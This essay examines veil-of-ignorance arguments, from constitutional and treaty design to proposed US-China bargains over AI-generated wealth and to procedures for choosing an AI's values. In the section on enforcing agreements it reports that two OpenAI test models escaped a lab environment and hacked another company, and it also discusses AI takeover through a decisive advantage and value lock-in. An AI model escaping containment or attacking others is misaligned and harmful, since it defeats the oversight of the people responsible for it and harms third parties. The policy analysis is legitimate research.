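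General wording makes it harder to single out individuals. The constitution also bans bills of attainder, by which a legislature punishes particular people without a trial. Vermeule uses imaginary laws against theft to show why a law needs to be both general and prospective. A law that condemns everyone who has already stolen is general, but legislators know whether they and their friends are thieves. A law that condemns any future thief named Vermeule is prospective, but everybody knows whom it is aimed at. Only a law against all future theft leaves the legislators themselves at some risk of punishment.

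Duration is a weaker tool here, for the same reasons that Mason's and Morris's arguments largely failed at Philadelphia. Judges who must follow their own precedents have some reason to be impartial, since protecting a left-wing speaker now may mean protecting a right-wing one later. But they can make a ruling so narrow that it will never apply again. In *Bush v. Gore*, which decided the presidential election of 2000, the Supreme Court limited its reasoning to the circumstances of that case. Later judges can also reinterpret a precedent they dislike. Politicians who expect this may see no point in restraining themselves.

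Delaying a decision's effect can make people less certain how it will affect them, because it excludes the years they can predict. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next election of representatives. A member who may lose her seat could be voting a pay rise to the rival who replaces her. The rule does less to restrain members who are sure to be re-elected, because they expect to receive the rise themselves.

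A fixed starting date may create no uncertainty. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Vermeule notes that when Congress passed the ban in 1807, it had no doubt about who would gain or lose.

A drafter can also exclude people from a benefit altogether. In 1791 the French Constituent Assembly made its own members ineligible for the first legislature under the new constitution, so that they would not give that legislature too much power in the hope of sitting in it. Vermeule calls this a conflict-of-interest rule, because the members were certain that they would not benefit. *Expressive and Instrumental Voting* warns that a small group of drafters may set itself up as an oligarchy, and the exclusion addresses that danger directly, without depending on anyone being uncertain.

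Random assignment would create uncertainty most directly. Vermeule imagines legislators who do not know which district they will represent, and mentions a proposal to draw Supreme Court panels by lot from lower-court judges. Ordinary law already uses lots to choose jury pools and panels of judges, and ancient Greece and Rome chose some officials by lot. The American constitution hardly uses lots. Vermeule suggests that the framers valued reason too highly to leave such matters to chance.

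### What is lost when people know less

Knowledge that lets people favour themselves often also helps them make good decisions. An official who used to work in an industry may be biased towards it, but she also understands it. Vermeule gives the example of delaying every law for ten years. Legislators would know little about their own interests that far ahead, but the country would always live under laws written by people who couldn't have known its present problems. This is a serious problem for the pool that starts twenty years from now, because voters would be choosing the size of the transfer for an economy they cannot foresee.

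People may also do less if they have nothing to gain. Vermeule uses this to explain why the constitution applies veil rules mainly to Congress and rarely to the president. The framers feared that legislatures would pass too many laws to benefit factions, so they were content to slow Congress down. They wanted an energetic president and accepted that he would sometimes act out of ambition.

Vermeule rejects loss of information as a full explanation for this pattern because it could explain any pattern, given suitable assumptions about how much the loss matters. His own explanation is more specific and fits what Madison and Alexander Hamilton wrote. But he offers it as an interpretation of the constitution and does not test whether legislators behind these veils behave more impartially or do less.

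### Treaties and acid rain

Treaties are closer than national constitutions to the unanimity Buchanan and Tullock had in mind, because a treaty generally binds only the states that accept it. The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989 that the same kind of uncertainty helps states create international regimes, which are lasting sets of rules for shared problems such as pollution or fishing.

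The economist Carsten Helm took up this idea in a 1998 study of acid rain in Europe. Sulphur from power stations crosses borders and damages lakes and forests. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, states promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. Negotiators who do not know exactly who would gain from a more detailed rule would be expected to choose a general one, such as a single percentage for everyone. But a single percentage is also easier to negotiate than a separate figure for each country.

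Britain refused to sign. The wind carried much of Britain's sulphur towards Scandinavia, so the government could foresee that it would pay for a cut that largely benefited others. It argued that the science was too uncertain to justify the cost. Uncertainty about the damage delayed action because Britain was much more certain about what it would gain or lose from the cut.

Uncertainty about who will gain from a rule can help people agree on it, but if they don't know whether anyone will gain, they may agree to do nothing. Suppose several states in identical positions are considering a cut in sulphur emissions. The cut would cost each state 10 and bring it a benefit of 30 if sulphur harms forests, but no benefit otherwise. At even odds, cutting now has an expected value of 5 for each state. If a year of research would settle whether sulphur is harmful, the states could instead wait and cut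 only if it is. Waiting has an expected value of 10 for each, before subtracting the expected damage from the delay. They will therefore all choose to wait unless the delay would cost each state more than 10 if sulphur turned out to be harmful.

By 1994, when the Oslo Protocol was signed, researchers could estimate where each country's sulphur fell and how much of it the soil could absorb. States now accepted different targets, and Britain agreed to cut its emissions by 80% from the 1980 level by 2010. Better knowledge seems to have helped states agree, although British power companies were also switching from coal to gas, which made the cuts cheaper.

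### Voigt's verdict

Voigt concludes that evidence from actual politics, like the experiments, has refuted the main conjectures about veils.

His doubts are reasonable, because constitution-makers often know enough about their positions to bargain over them, and the acid rain treaties became more demanding as states learned more. More uncertainty therefore does not always produce more agreement.

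As with the experiments, though, this evidence does not refute Buchanan and Tullock's narrower claim about agreement. They would expect delegates with little uncertainty about their own futures to vote for their visible interests. A fairer test would compare reforms that take effect at once with similar reforms that the same legislature delays for many years. If Buchanan and Tullock are right, the delayed reforms should win wider support among the groups that would lose from immediate change.

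## Sharing wealth and power before anyone knows who will lead in AI

Legislators sometimes delay when a law takes effect so that they cannot tell whom it will help. A fast-changing technology may create the same uncertainty without anyone planning it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that AI already puts people behind a real veil of ignorance, because nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, when, or where. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Since most people are risk averse about wealth, it would be in their interest to set up an insurance-like scheme now that shares out some of the gains later.

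Bostrom and his co-authors think people are risk averse about power too. Most would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Giving everyone some inalienable rights would insure them against losing control of their own lives.

### Large changes and uncertain positions

The more change people expect from AI, the less they can predict about their future positions from their present ones. A programmer who expects little change can predict that she will stay well paid. If she expects AI to do everything she is paid for, her best guess about her future moves closer to an average person's life, so she has a selfish reason to want that life to be tolerable. At the extreme, she would have an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position, as in Harsanyi's thought experiment.

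But people can expect enormous change and still have a good idea of their own place in it. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which wealth and influence become more unequal, from permutation, in which people's future wealth depends less on what they have today. If AI replaces most labour, more income will go to the owners of capital, and someone who already owns a lot of it can expect to gain. Only permutation makes people less certain of their own future position. Bostrom and colleagues think extreme forms of both are more likely with advanced AI than without it, but they don't claim that either will happen.

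Permutation can also leave people with very unequal prospects. Suppose a prize of 100 will go to one of two people, and the richer one holds nine of the ten lottery tickets. If utility is the square root of wealth, he values his chance the same as a sure 81, and she values hers the same as a sure 1. He would refuse an equal split, but both would accept 85 for him and 15 for her, which insures them both and leaves him much richer.

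### A bargain between two powers

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, works out a bargain between the United States and China. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The setting is an intelligence explosion, very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI. One country might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

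In the model, exactly one of the two countries will gain this advantage if they make no deal. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so a rise from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing 0.

If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, its expected utility without a deal is 4*p* and its certainty equivalent is 10⁴ᵖ units. At even odds, the certainty equivalent is 10² = 100 units for each country. Each would accept any guaranteed amount above 100, even though the race would give it about 5,000 on average. Together they need only 200 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide.

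| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split gives each country 5,000 units, which has a utility of 3.70. Both countries therefore prefer it to the race when the US chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. The coastal and inland voters accepted equal sharing only when the chance was between about 44% and 56%.

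The range is so much wider here partly because the loser is almost ruined and partly because logarithmic utility implies more risk aversion than square-root utility. With square-root utility and the same payoffs, both countries would accept an even split only between about 30% and 70%. With logarithmic utility but a loser who keeps 1,000 units, the range would be about 26% to 74%. The model's optimistic result therefore depends heavily on how governments value resources and how badly they expect to do if they lose.

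### The cost of waiting

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter version of the argument, concludes that countries must make these deals "early, or never". Once everybody knows who has won, the winner has no reason to insure against losing. Even before then, the surplus from a deal shrinks on average as news arrives about who is likely to win.

Suppose the US chance is 80%, and next year's research will move it to either 95% or 65%, with equal probability. The average must still be 80%, because rational people who expected news to move the odds in a particular direction would already have revised them. But the surplus will be 3,689 at 95% and 9,577 at 65%, an average of 6,633, compared with 8,409 today. The average falls because a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it.

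The leader may still prefer to wait. Suppose each country always gets the least it would accept plus half the surplus. The United States would get 5,789 units by agreeing today, but either 8,154 or 5,187 by waiting until next year, an average of 6,670. Forethought replies that China can offer better terms now to make up the difference.

In this example, the United States values its prospects next year the same as a certain 6,503 units, and China values its own the same as 2,981. If they agree today on 6,750 and 3,250, both do better than by waiting. But the two certainty equivalents add up to 9,484, so agreeing early gains them only about 516 units together, much less than the fall of 1,776 in the average surplus. If they wait, they lose protection against a worse bargaining position, but they will still have 10,000 units to divide if they make a deal next year. Forethought is therefore wrong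 to treat the lost surplus as destroyed by delay. Waiting is much more dangerous if one of them might win outright in the meantime.

### Ambition, overconfidence and secrets

As with the income pool, a deal would gain nothing if both countries valued each additional unit as much as the last. At even odds, each would demand about 5,000 units, using up all 10,000. A government that wants its people to be rich and safe may well run out of uses for resources long before it has 10,000 units, but one that wants to shape the whole future to fit its ideology may not. If only one country has that second goal, a deal is still possible at even odds, but that country will insist on at least half.

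Two overconfident countries could still agree to an even split. Each would accept it unless it put its own chance of winning above about 92.5%, so both could be 90% sure of winning and still sign. With square-root utility, that limit would fall to about 70%. In the pooling example, by contrast, estimates of 60% on each side were enough to prevent equal sharing.

Forethought assumes that both countries know and agree on the odds, but one may know something the other doesn't. Suppose China thinks the odds are even, while the United States knows whether it has made a breakthrough. The United States has a 95% chance of winning if it has, and a 5% chance if it hasn't. If China offers half, the United States accepts only if it has no breakthrough. China will then realise that its own chance of winning was 95% and that it didn't need to offer so much.

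China could instead offer 7,000 units, which the United States would accept either way, and keep 3,000, far more than its minimum of 100. But the United States would then have a reason to hint at a breakthrough it hasn't made, just as each worker in a state firm could claim to be the one who would lose most by leaving. If the secret could move the odds only as far as 80% or 20%, the United States would accept half in either case, and the secret would do no harm.

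Inspections could reveal the truth, but they would also show both countries which one was ahead, so the countries would do better to sign an agreement before they inspect.

### Everyone else

The United States and China can divide the wealth and power from AI between themselves without asking anyone else. A country with no chance of leading in AI can't threaten to race them, and they don't need its consent. In Buchanan and Tullock's argument, uncertainty about the future protects people only if their consent is necessary.

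Forethought says that such a deal improves the prospects of both parties and hurts nobody else. That is plausible if one country would otherwise take everything, but less so if the deal helps the two powers claim resources in space that other countries might have shared. Forethought also argues that two surviving powers would be better for the world than one, because people could compare different systems and perhaps move between them. The powers could also spend some of their surplus on goods that benefit everyone. These benefits give outsiders reason to welcome the deal, but they give neither government a selfish reason to include other countries.

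Bostrom and colleagues argue for sharing on grounds of fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears her share of the risk that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, so fairness requires that she also get some of the benefit if it goes well. This argument does not depend on people being uncertain about their own future. It applies even to officials in Washington and Beijing, who know they will not turn out to be villagers in Azerbaijan.

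### Holding the winner to the deal

A country that gains a decisive strategic advantage can break the deal and take everything. A reader of Forethought's shorter article objected in a comment that powerful parties have often broken their agreements.

The model's assumption about risk also helps deter a country from breaking away from an even split. The country gains only 0.30 in utility if it succeeds, and loses 3.70 if it fails and ends up with 1 unit. A chance of failure above about 8% is therefore enough to deter it. If the country valued every unit equally, the chance of failure would have to be about 50%. But a country with a decisive strategic advantage has almost no chance of failing, so enforcement has to stop either side from getting that far ahead.

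Forethought discusses several ways to do this:

- **Growing in step.** The two countries expand at matching rates, and each retaliates against small breaches by the other. This replaces one decisive event with repeated dealings. Each must be able to see what the other is building. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty used a related idea when it limited defences against nuclear weapons, so that both sides stayed vulnerable to retaliation.
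- **Binding themselves.** Each country gives AI systems the power to punish breaches, including its own. The other must be able to check that those systems will really do so.
- **Building a joint enforcer.** The countries design an AI-controlled force that is strong enough to defeat either of them. In the past, whoever captured such a force would have ruled everyone, but Forethought suggests that AI systems could be hard to tamper with and easy to verify.
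- **Merging functions.** The countries come to depend on each other, as European states did when they combined their trade policies and currencies.

Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some combination of these mechanisms could work, though it acknowledges that a country might develop the decisive technology in secret and that leaders may find the mechanisms too strange. Recent events are a reason for more caution about the proposals that rely on AI enforcers. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports OpenAI's disclosure that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. A government would need far better evidence that such systems are reliable before giving them control of an army.

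Forethought points out that a deal can be worth signing even if it is not certain to hold. Suppose two countries are equally likely to lead in AI, and a country that keeps to an even split will be left with 1 unit if its rival cheats. It should still sign if it thinks the rival is more than about 54% likely to keep its word.

Individuals can enforce agreements in court, which makes some private insurance easier. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob each have an even chance of receiving 100 or 10 units, depending on the size of the whole economy. Annie is indifferent to risk, while Bob has logarithmic utility. If Bob pays Annie 30 in the rich case and she pays him 8 in the poor case, her average rises from 55 to 66 and his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5. Someone who does not mind risk may veto a common pool, but here Annie profits from selling insurance.

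A contract to share future wealth is difficult to secure because much of the money may not exist yet. If governments auction new resources, such as rights to collect sunlight in space, people can back the contract by depositing part of their present wealth with a third party. But if governments give every citizen a share later, present wealth may be tiny in comparison, and courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce a transfer of income from a contract that does not yet exist.

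### Deciding too early

People may regret these deals even if they understood the odds. A person might sell his claim to future resources because he can't imagine wanting more than a comfortable income, and later think of many good uses for those resources. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Many people, struggling with high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

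Forethought proposes tests of understanding for people who want to make such deals, limits on how much they can stake, and ways to cancel a deal that was clearly a mistake when they made it. A cancellation clause is risky because whoever loses will want to call the deal a mistake. Judges would have to separate bad reasoning from bad luck, and a powerful country could pressure them.

Countries could also agree for a limited time. Forethought's example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be to them. But in a race for AI, the country that is ahead when the agreement expires can demand better terms. If countries expect that, they may start competing for the lead long before the deadline.

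A limit on stakes looks more promising, because most of the benefit of insurance comes from avoiding ruin. Forethought suggests, as an illustration, that nobody should be able to stake more than 10% of their eventual claim. Suppose the two powers had equal chances of winning and adopted a similar limit, with the winner giving the loser 10% of its resources. Each power's expected utility would then rise by about 87% as much as it would under an even split.

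### Shares and rules

An even split between the United States and China is a contract that sets each country's share, whereas Buchanan and Tullock were concerned with general rules for whatever situations arise. Calling it a deal behind a veil can hide how much the parties still have to bargain over. At even odds, any split that gives the United States between 100 and 9,900 units is better for both countries than the race, and the model doesn't determine which split they should choose.

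A rule would describe a position instead of naming a country. For example, it could require any state or company whose income exceeds a tenth of world output to pay a fixed percentage of that income into a fund that pays everyone equally. Bostrom and colleagues do not propose this rule, but it would serve two of their aims, giving everyone some benefit and letting nobody fall below a guaranteed floor. They estimate that if world output grew 50 to 75 times, 5% of it could give every person $40,000 a year. They think the important thing is for an extremely rich state to give 0.1% of its output instead of nothing.

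Adding a rule of this kind to Forethought's model shows that even a small payment can make a large difference. In the next table, the winning country gives the loser part of its 10,000 units.

| Share the winner gives | Winner and loser end up with | Certainty equivalent at even odds | A country accepts if its chance of winning is below | Chance of failure that deters a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
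| 0.1% | 9,990 and 11 | 331 | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 9,900 and 101 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9,000 and 1,001 | 3,001 | 98.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5,000 and 5,001 | 5,000 | 92.5% | 7.5% |

At even odds, a transfer of 1% makes the race ten times as valuable to each country, and a country that is 99% sure of winning would still accept it. The winner also has very little reason to break the rule. This is a much more realistic starting point than dividing the future in half, but it leaves nearly all the power with the winner and so does little for pluralism.

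The countries would still disagree about the percentage. If the US has an 80% chance of winning, it would prefer a rule that makes the winner give up about 20%, while China would prefer about 80%. They would also have to define income and output well enough that the winner could not use accounting to avoid sharing. But they would be arguing over one number that applies to whoever wins, and the rule could also include people outside both countries.

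### The agreements of 2026

In July 2026, employees of companies building the most advanced AI models published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in one early count. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It warns that progress could outrun people's ability to control AI, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

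The signatories were uncertain about how fast AI would improve, but the letter neither mentions uncertainty about who will lead nor proposes sharing wealth or power. Fear of a common danger is a simpler explanation for their agreement, especially since, according to Gold, OpenAI had disclosed its models' escape only a week earlier.

The letter's wording also made it easy to agree. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises it for asking only for preparation, so that people could sign without thinking a slowdown was needed yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much some signatories' views differed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. They can all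 support research into the tools, but may well disagree again over when to use them.

In September, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums it up as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the commitments include internal controls on models, a team to check those controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to appoint auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027.

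The accord looks more like a general rule, because the same terms apply to six companies that cannot be sure which of them will lead. Each might accept checks on itself so that its rivals face them too. But there are other good explanations for why they signed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a federal investigation of leading AI companies and concern over recent breaches by AI agents, and notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Companies under such pressure have reason to sign a voluntary promise even if they feel sure of their future positions.

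The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the United States prefers the term "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as also expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release.

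After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced a more definite agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead, and the United States had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips that week. Both countries gain from avoiding an accidental war, whichever is ahead, so they could agree on this rule even if they had no doubt about who would lead.

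Neither government has publicly offered the other a share of future resources. At the Shenzhen summit, President Trump said that the United States led the world in AI and would not let global regulation restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* ("Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the APEC summit"). In Forethought's model, even a government that is 90% sure of winning should prefer taking half the resources to racing. American leaders may doubt that China would keep such a deal, or they may value winning for its own sake. They may also not expect the winner to take everything, which would give them much less reason to insure against losing.

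## Agreeing on how an AI's values should be chosen

A treaty that shared out the wealth from AI would not settle what the most powerful AI systems should aim at. People disagree about that because of their moral beliefs as well as their interests. If an AI were one day to manage most of the world's land, conservationists would want it to leave wild nature alone, while reformers would want it to end the suffering of wild animals, even if it had to remake whole ecosystems. Neither group would give up its aim, but they might still agree on a procedure for deciding what the AI will do.

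In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that people should look for a fair way to choose principles for AI instead of trying to build the true moral theory into machines. He doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth. Even someone who discovered the truth could not expect to convince everyone by evidence and reasoning alone, so an AI built on it would impose one person's values on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel asks which principles free and equal people could accept while keeping their different values.

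Some principles may already have wide support. People accept human rights for many reasons, some because they think life is sacred and others because rights promote welfare. But the rights with the most support, such as protection from violence, rule out certain actions without settling what an AI should do with the land. Gabriel also discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found agreement on principles such as fairness and transparency but disagreement about what these require. Some people think a fair AI only has to be unbiased, while others think everyone must share in its benefits. Agreeing on a word such as "fairness" may only postpone the dispute, as with "serious difficulty" in the shock fund.

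Another way to agree on an AI's values is to choose them behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks that people who did not know their social position or moral beliefs would probably want AI to be safe and would forbid actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to want some human control and to oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. These are sensible guesses, but conservationists and reformers could accept all of them and still disagree about the land.

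*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also favours principles that people with different values could agree on. The paper acknowledges that they may not agree, but the hope is that they will at least negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes. That is easier, since neither group wants an AI that ruins the land for everyone.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Gabriel later helped test the veil experimentally. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

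Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were really computer programs. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. One principle was to collect as many trees as possible by helping in the dense fields, and the other was to help the people with the sparsest fields. Participants expected a larger bonus for a larger harvest. Some chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose after.

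| Study | Design | People recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the harvest | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Live game with a moving avatar | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" only | 235 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. For example, that would raise the share of people choosing this principle from 50% to 72%. The estimate of 9.3 is very imprecise, so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

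After the harvest, the researchers randomly gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now gain more from the other principle. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen without it. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen the largest total harvest. When they would gain more from switching, 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 33% of those who had chosen without it.

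This is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, because the second round was hypothetical and people lost nothing by keeping their choice. Many people without the veil had probably chosen to help sparse fields because their own field was sparse, so it is not surprising that they switched when they got a dense one.

Weidinger and colleagues think fairness mattered more than caution. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that fair. In study 4, the veil still had an effect even though there was nobody else to treat fairly. That result is closer to Hörisch's finding that much of a veil's effect comes from people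 protecting themselves against ending up badly off.

As in most of the earlier experiments, nobody had to accept anyone else's choice, so the results are weak evidence about agreement. The veil also hid people's fields but not their values. Political views explained very little of the variation in choices, so Weidinger and colleagues suggest that the veil may help people with different politics to agree. That is encouraging for questions about who should get help, but a reformer behind this veil would still know that she wanted reform.

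*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts Frohlich and Oppenheimer's income-distribution experiment to groups of AI agents. Such a study can show which principles the agents agree on, but not whether people with something to lose would accept them.

### People who can foresee the result

Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, calls institutions "congealed tastes", which sums up the main objection to seeking agreement on a procedure. People who know what they want and can predict a procedure's outcome will judge the procedure by that outcome, so their dispute over outcomes becomes a dispute over rules.

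Suppose that 60% of people are conservationists and 40% are reformers. The AI would manage all the land as conservationists wish under majority rule, but only 60% of it under a proportional split, with the other 40% managed as reformers wish. Everyone can see this before choosing the procedure, so the argument about the land becomes an argument about the procedure, with conservationists supporting majority rule and reformers supporting the split.

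Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, discuss Riker's view and note that losers who dislike a result can try to change the rules, introduce new options, leave, or move the decision elsewhere. Reformers who lost the vote could, for example, ask a court to decide or build their own AI.

The winners can change the rules too. In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle (2016) describes how a bare majority in the US Senate could get around the requirement for a two-thirds vote to end debate on a change to its rules. The majority leader would announce that each newly elected Senate starts without rules, and the majority would vote to support him. Shepsle concludes that a group that governs itself can't commit to keeping its own rules.

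Sometimes voters can't predict the result because majority rule has no stable winner. Suppose three equal groups rank three aims for an AI. The first group's order is liberty, equality, nature. The second's is equality, nature, liberty, and the third's is nature, liberty, equality. Liberty then beats equality, equality beats nature, and nature beats liberty, each by two groups to one. The result depends on the order of the votes, so the groups will fight over who sets that order. *Constitutional stability* argues that institutions limit how far such cycles can go. These limits make politics less chaotic, but they also make it easier to see whom the institutions will favour.

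### Not knowing what one will come to value

The best reply to Riker's objection is that people may not know what they would value after long reflection. A conservationist might study animal minds for twenty years and become a reformer. If she wants the AI to follow the values she would have then, she does not yet know whether to side with the conservationists or the reformers.

Suppose one of two groups ends up with 60% support after this reflection, and a person thinks she is equally likely to end up in either. Majority rule gives her group all the influence over the AI or none, while the proportional split gives it 60% or 40%. If she values a share of influence at its square root, majority rule is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.50 to her, and the split is worth ½ × √0.6 + ½ × √0.4 = 0.70. The next table compares her with people who value influence differently.

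| Value of a share *x* of influence | Majority rule | Proportional split |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| *x* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *x*² | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The person in the first row prefers the split unless her chance of ending up in the larger group exceeds about 74%, so she does not need to be completely unsure.

The second row is a bigger problem for moral disputes than for disputes about income. A reformer who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible may consider twice as much land twice as good, in which case uncertainty gives her no reason to prefer the split. Forethought notes that people with impartial moral aims may value additional resources more nearly in proportion to their amount than others do. The person in the last row, who thinks a partial victory is worth little, wants to gamble on a complete one.

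A split can still attract people in the second row if the groups care about different places. If conservationists care most about rainforests and reformers about grasslands, each group might get 80% of what it wants from half the land. The split is then worth 0.80 to everyone, which is much better than an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

It is hard to tell how uncertain people are about their values. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked American adults to choose between pairs of values for AI, such as safety and helpfulness. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders. The 1,649 people in the final sample gave the same answer both times for about 79% of pairs. They took nine seconds longer on pairs where they contradicted themselves, which the paper interprets as indifference rather than carelessness. People therefore seem to have no firm preference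 on about a fifth of these choices, although the survey can't show how many of their firm answers would stay the same after years of thought.

The reply also depends on people wanting their later values to count. A devout believer may regard losing her faith as corruption and want the AI to follow the values she has now. Her uncertainty about what she will believe in twenty years is then a reason to protect her present values and oppose a procedure that waits.

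### Bets on moral questions

Forethought proposes that people could use their moral uncertainty to make bets. In its example, Ava and Ben agree that there is a 10% chance that the best world is the one with the most total wellbeing. Ava thinks that if this is true, each unit of resources will do 100 times as much good as it otherwise would, while Ben values resources the same either way. Each will have 50 units whatever the answer.

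They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is right, and she will give him 6 of hers if it is wrong. Her expected moral impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, and his average holding rises from 50 units to 50.4. Both gain even though they agree on the odds, so their unanimity is not spurious like the duelists'.

Ava can at most double her holding, because Ben has nothing more to offer. If she were a small participant in a large market, she could trade away everything she would have if the theory were wrong, and her expected impact would rise about ninefold.

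Forethought suggests letting a future AI model decide who has won the bet. Ava and Ben would agree in advance on the wording of the question and on tests of the model's fairness and rigour. Forethought concedes that they would have to negotiate over which model to use and how to ask it. Riker's objection applies here too, because each will want the model that favours them if they can predict how different models will answer. Bettors may also be acting on moral mistakes that they will later regret.

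Such bets suit people whose aims depend on the answer to an open question. A reformer who is already certain that wild animals' suffering matters has no reason to give up land if a machine's answer is that it doesn't.

### A jointly built "consensus" AI

OscarD, a commenter on Forethought's shorter article, suggests that the United States and China build one superintelligence together. OscarD fears that two rival powers expanding into space could fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race. In one version, each country would have some influence in a "moral parliament", a procedure inside the AI that gives weight to several moral views. In a bolder version, the countries would agree on a few moral principles or just on a process of reflection, train the AI on both Western and Chinese texts, and let it act as it saw fit.

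OscarD thinks the two governments might accept the bolder version because each believes its own values are right and expects the AI to agree. This confidence makes agreement easier but also less trustworthy. Suppose each government is 80% sure that the AI will fully adopt its values, and values any share of influence at the square root of that share. Each then values the joint AI at 0.80 and half the influence at 0.71, so both choose the joint AI. But their actual chances can't add up to more than 100%, so the joint AI is worth at most 1.00 to the two governments together, while an even split is worth 1.41.

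The joint AI looks better when the alternative is a race. Suppose a race has a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing, and otherwise each is equally likely to win everything. The race is worth 0.40 to each country. At even odds the joint AI is worth 0.50, so even governments that are not overconfident would prefer it to racing. They would still do better with guaranteed shares, as in a moral parliament, if those shares were sure to last.

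Another reader, Michael Dickens, replies that countries able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. That way, they would not have to settle their dispute over values first.

### Choices that later people cannot undo

OscarD thinks that a joint superintelligence would also solve the problem of enforcement. But an AI strong enough to hold both governments to their agreement might be impossible to correct. This could lead to lock-in, an arrangement that later people cannot realistically undo. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI could make it feasible to preserve a chosen set of values for millions of years, though it doesn't say how likely this is. An institution run by AI systems could store copies of those values in many places, and consult a fresh copy of an AI that still had the original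 values when it faced a difficult decision.

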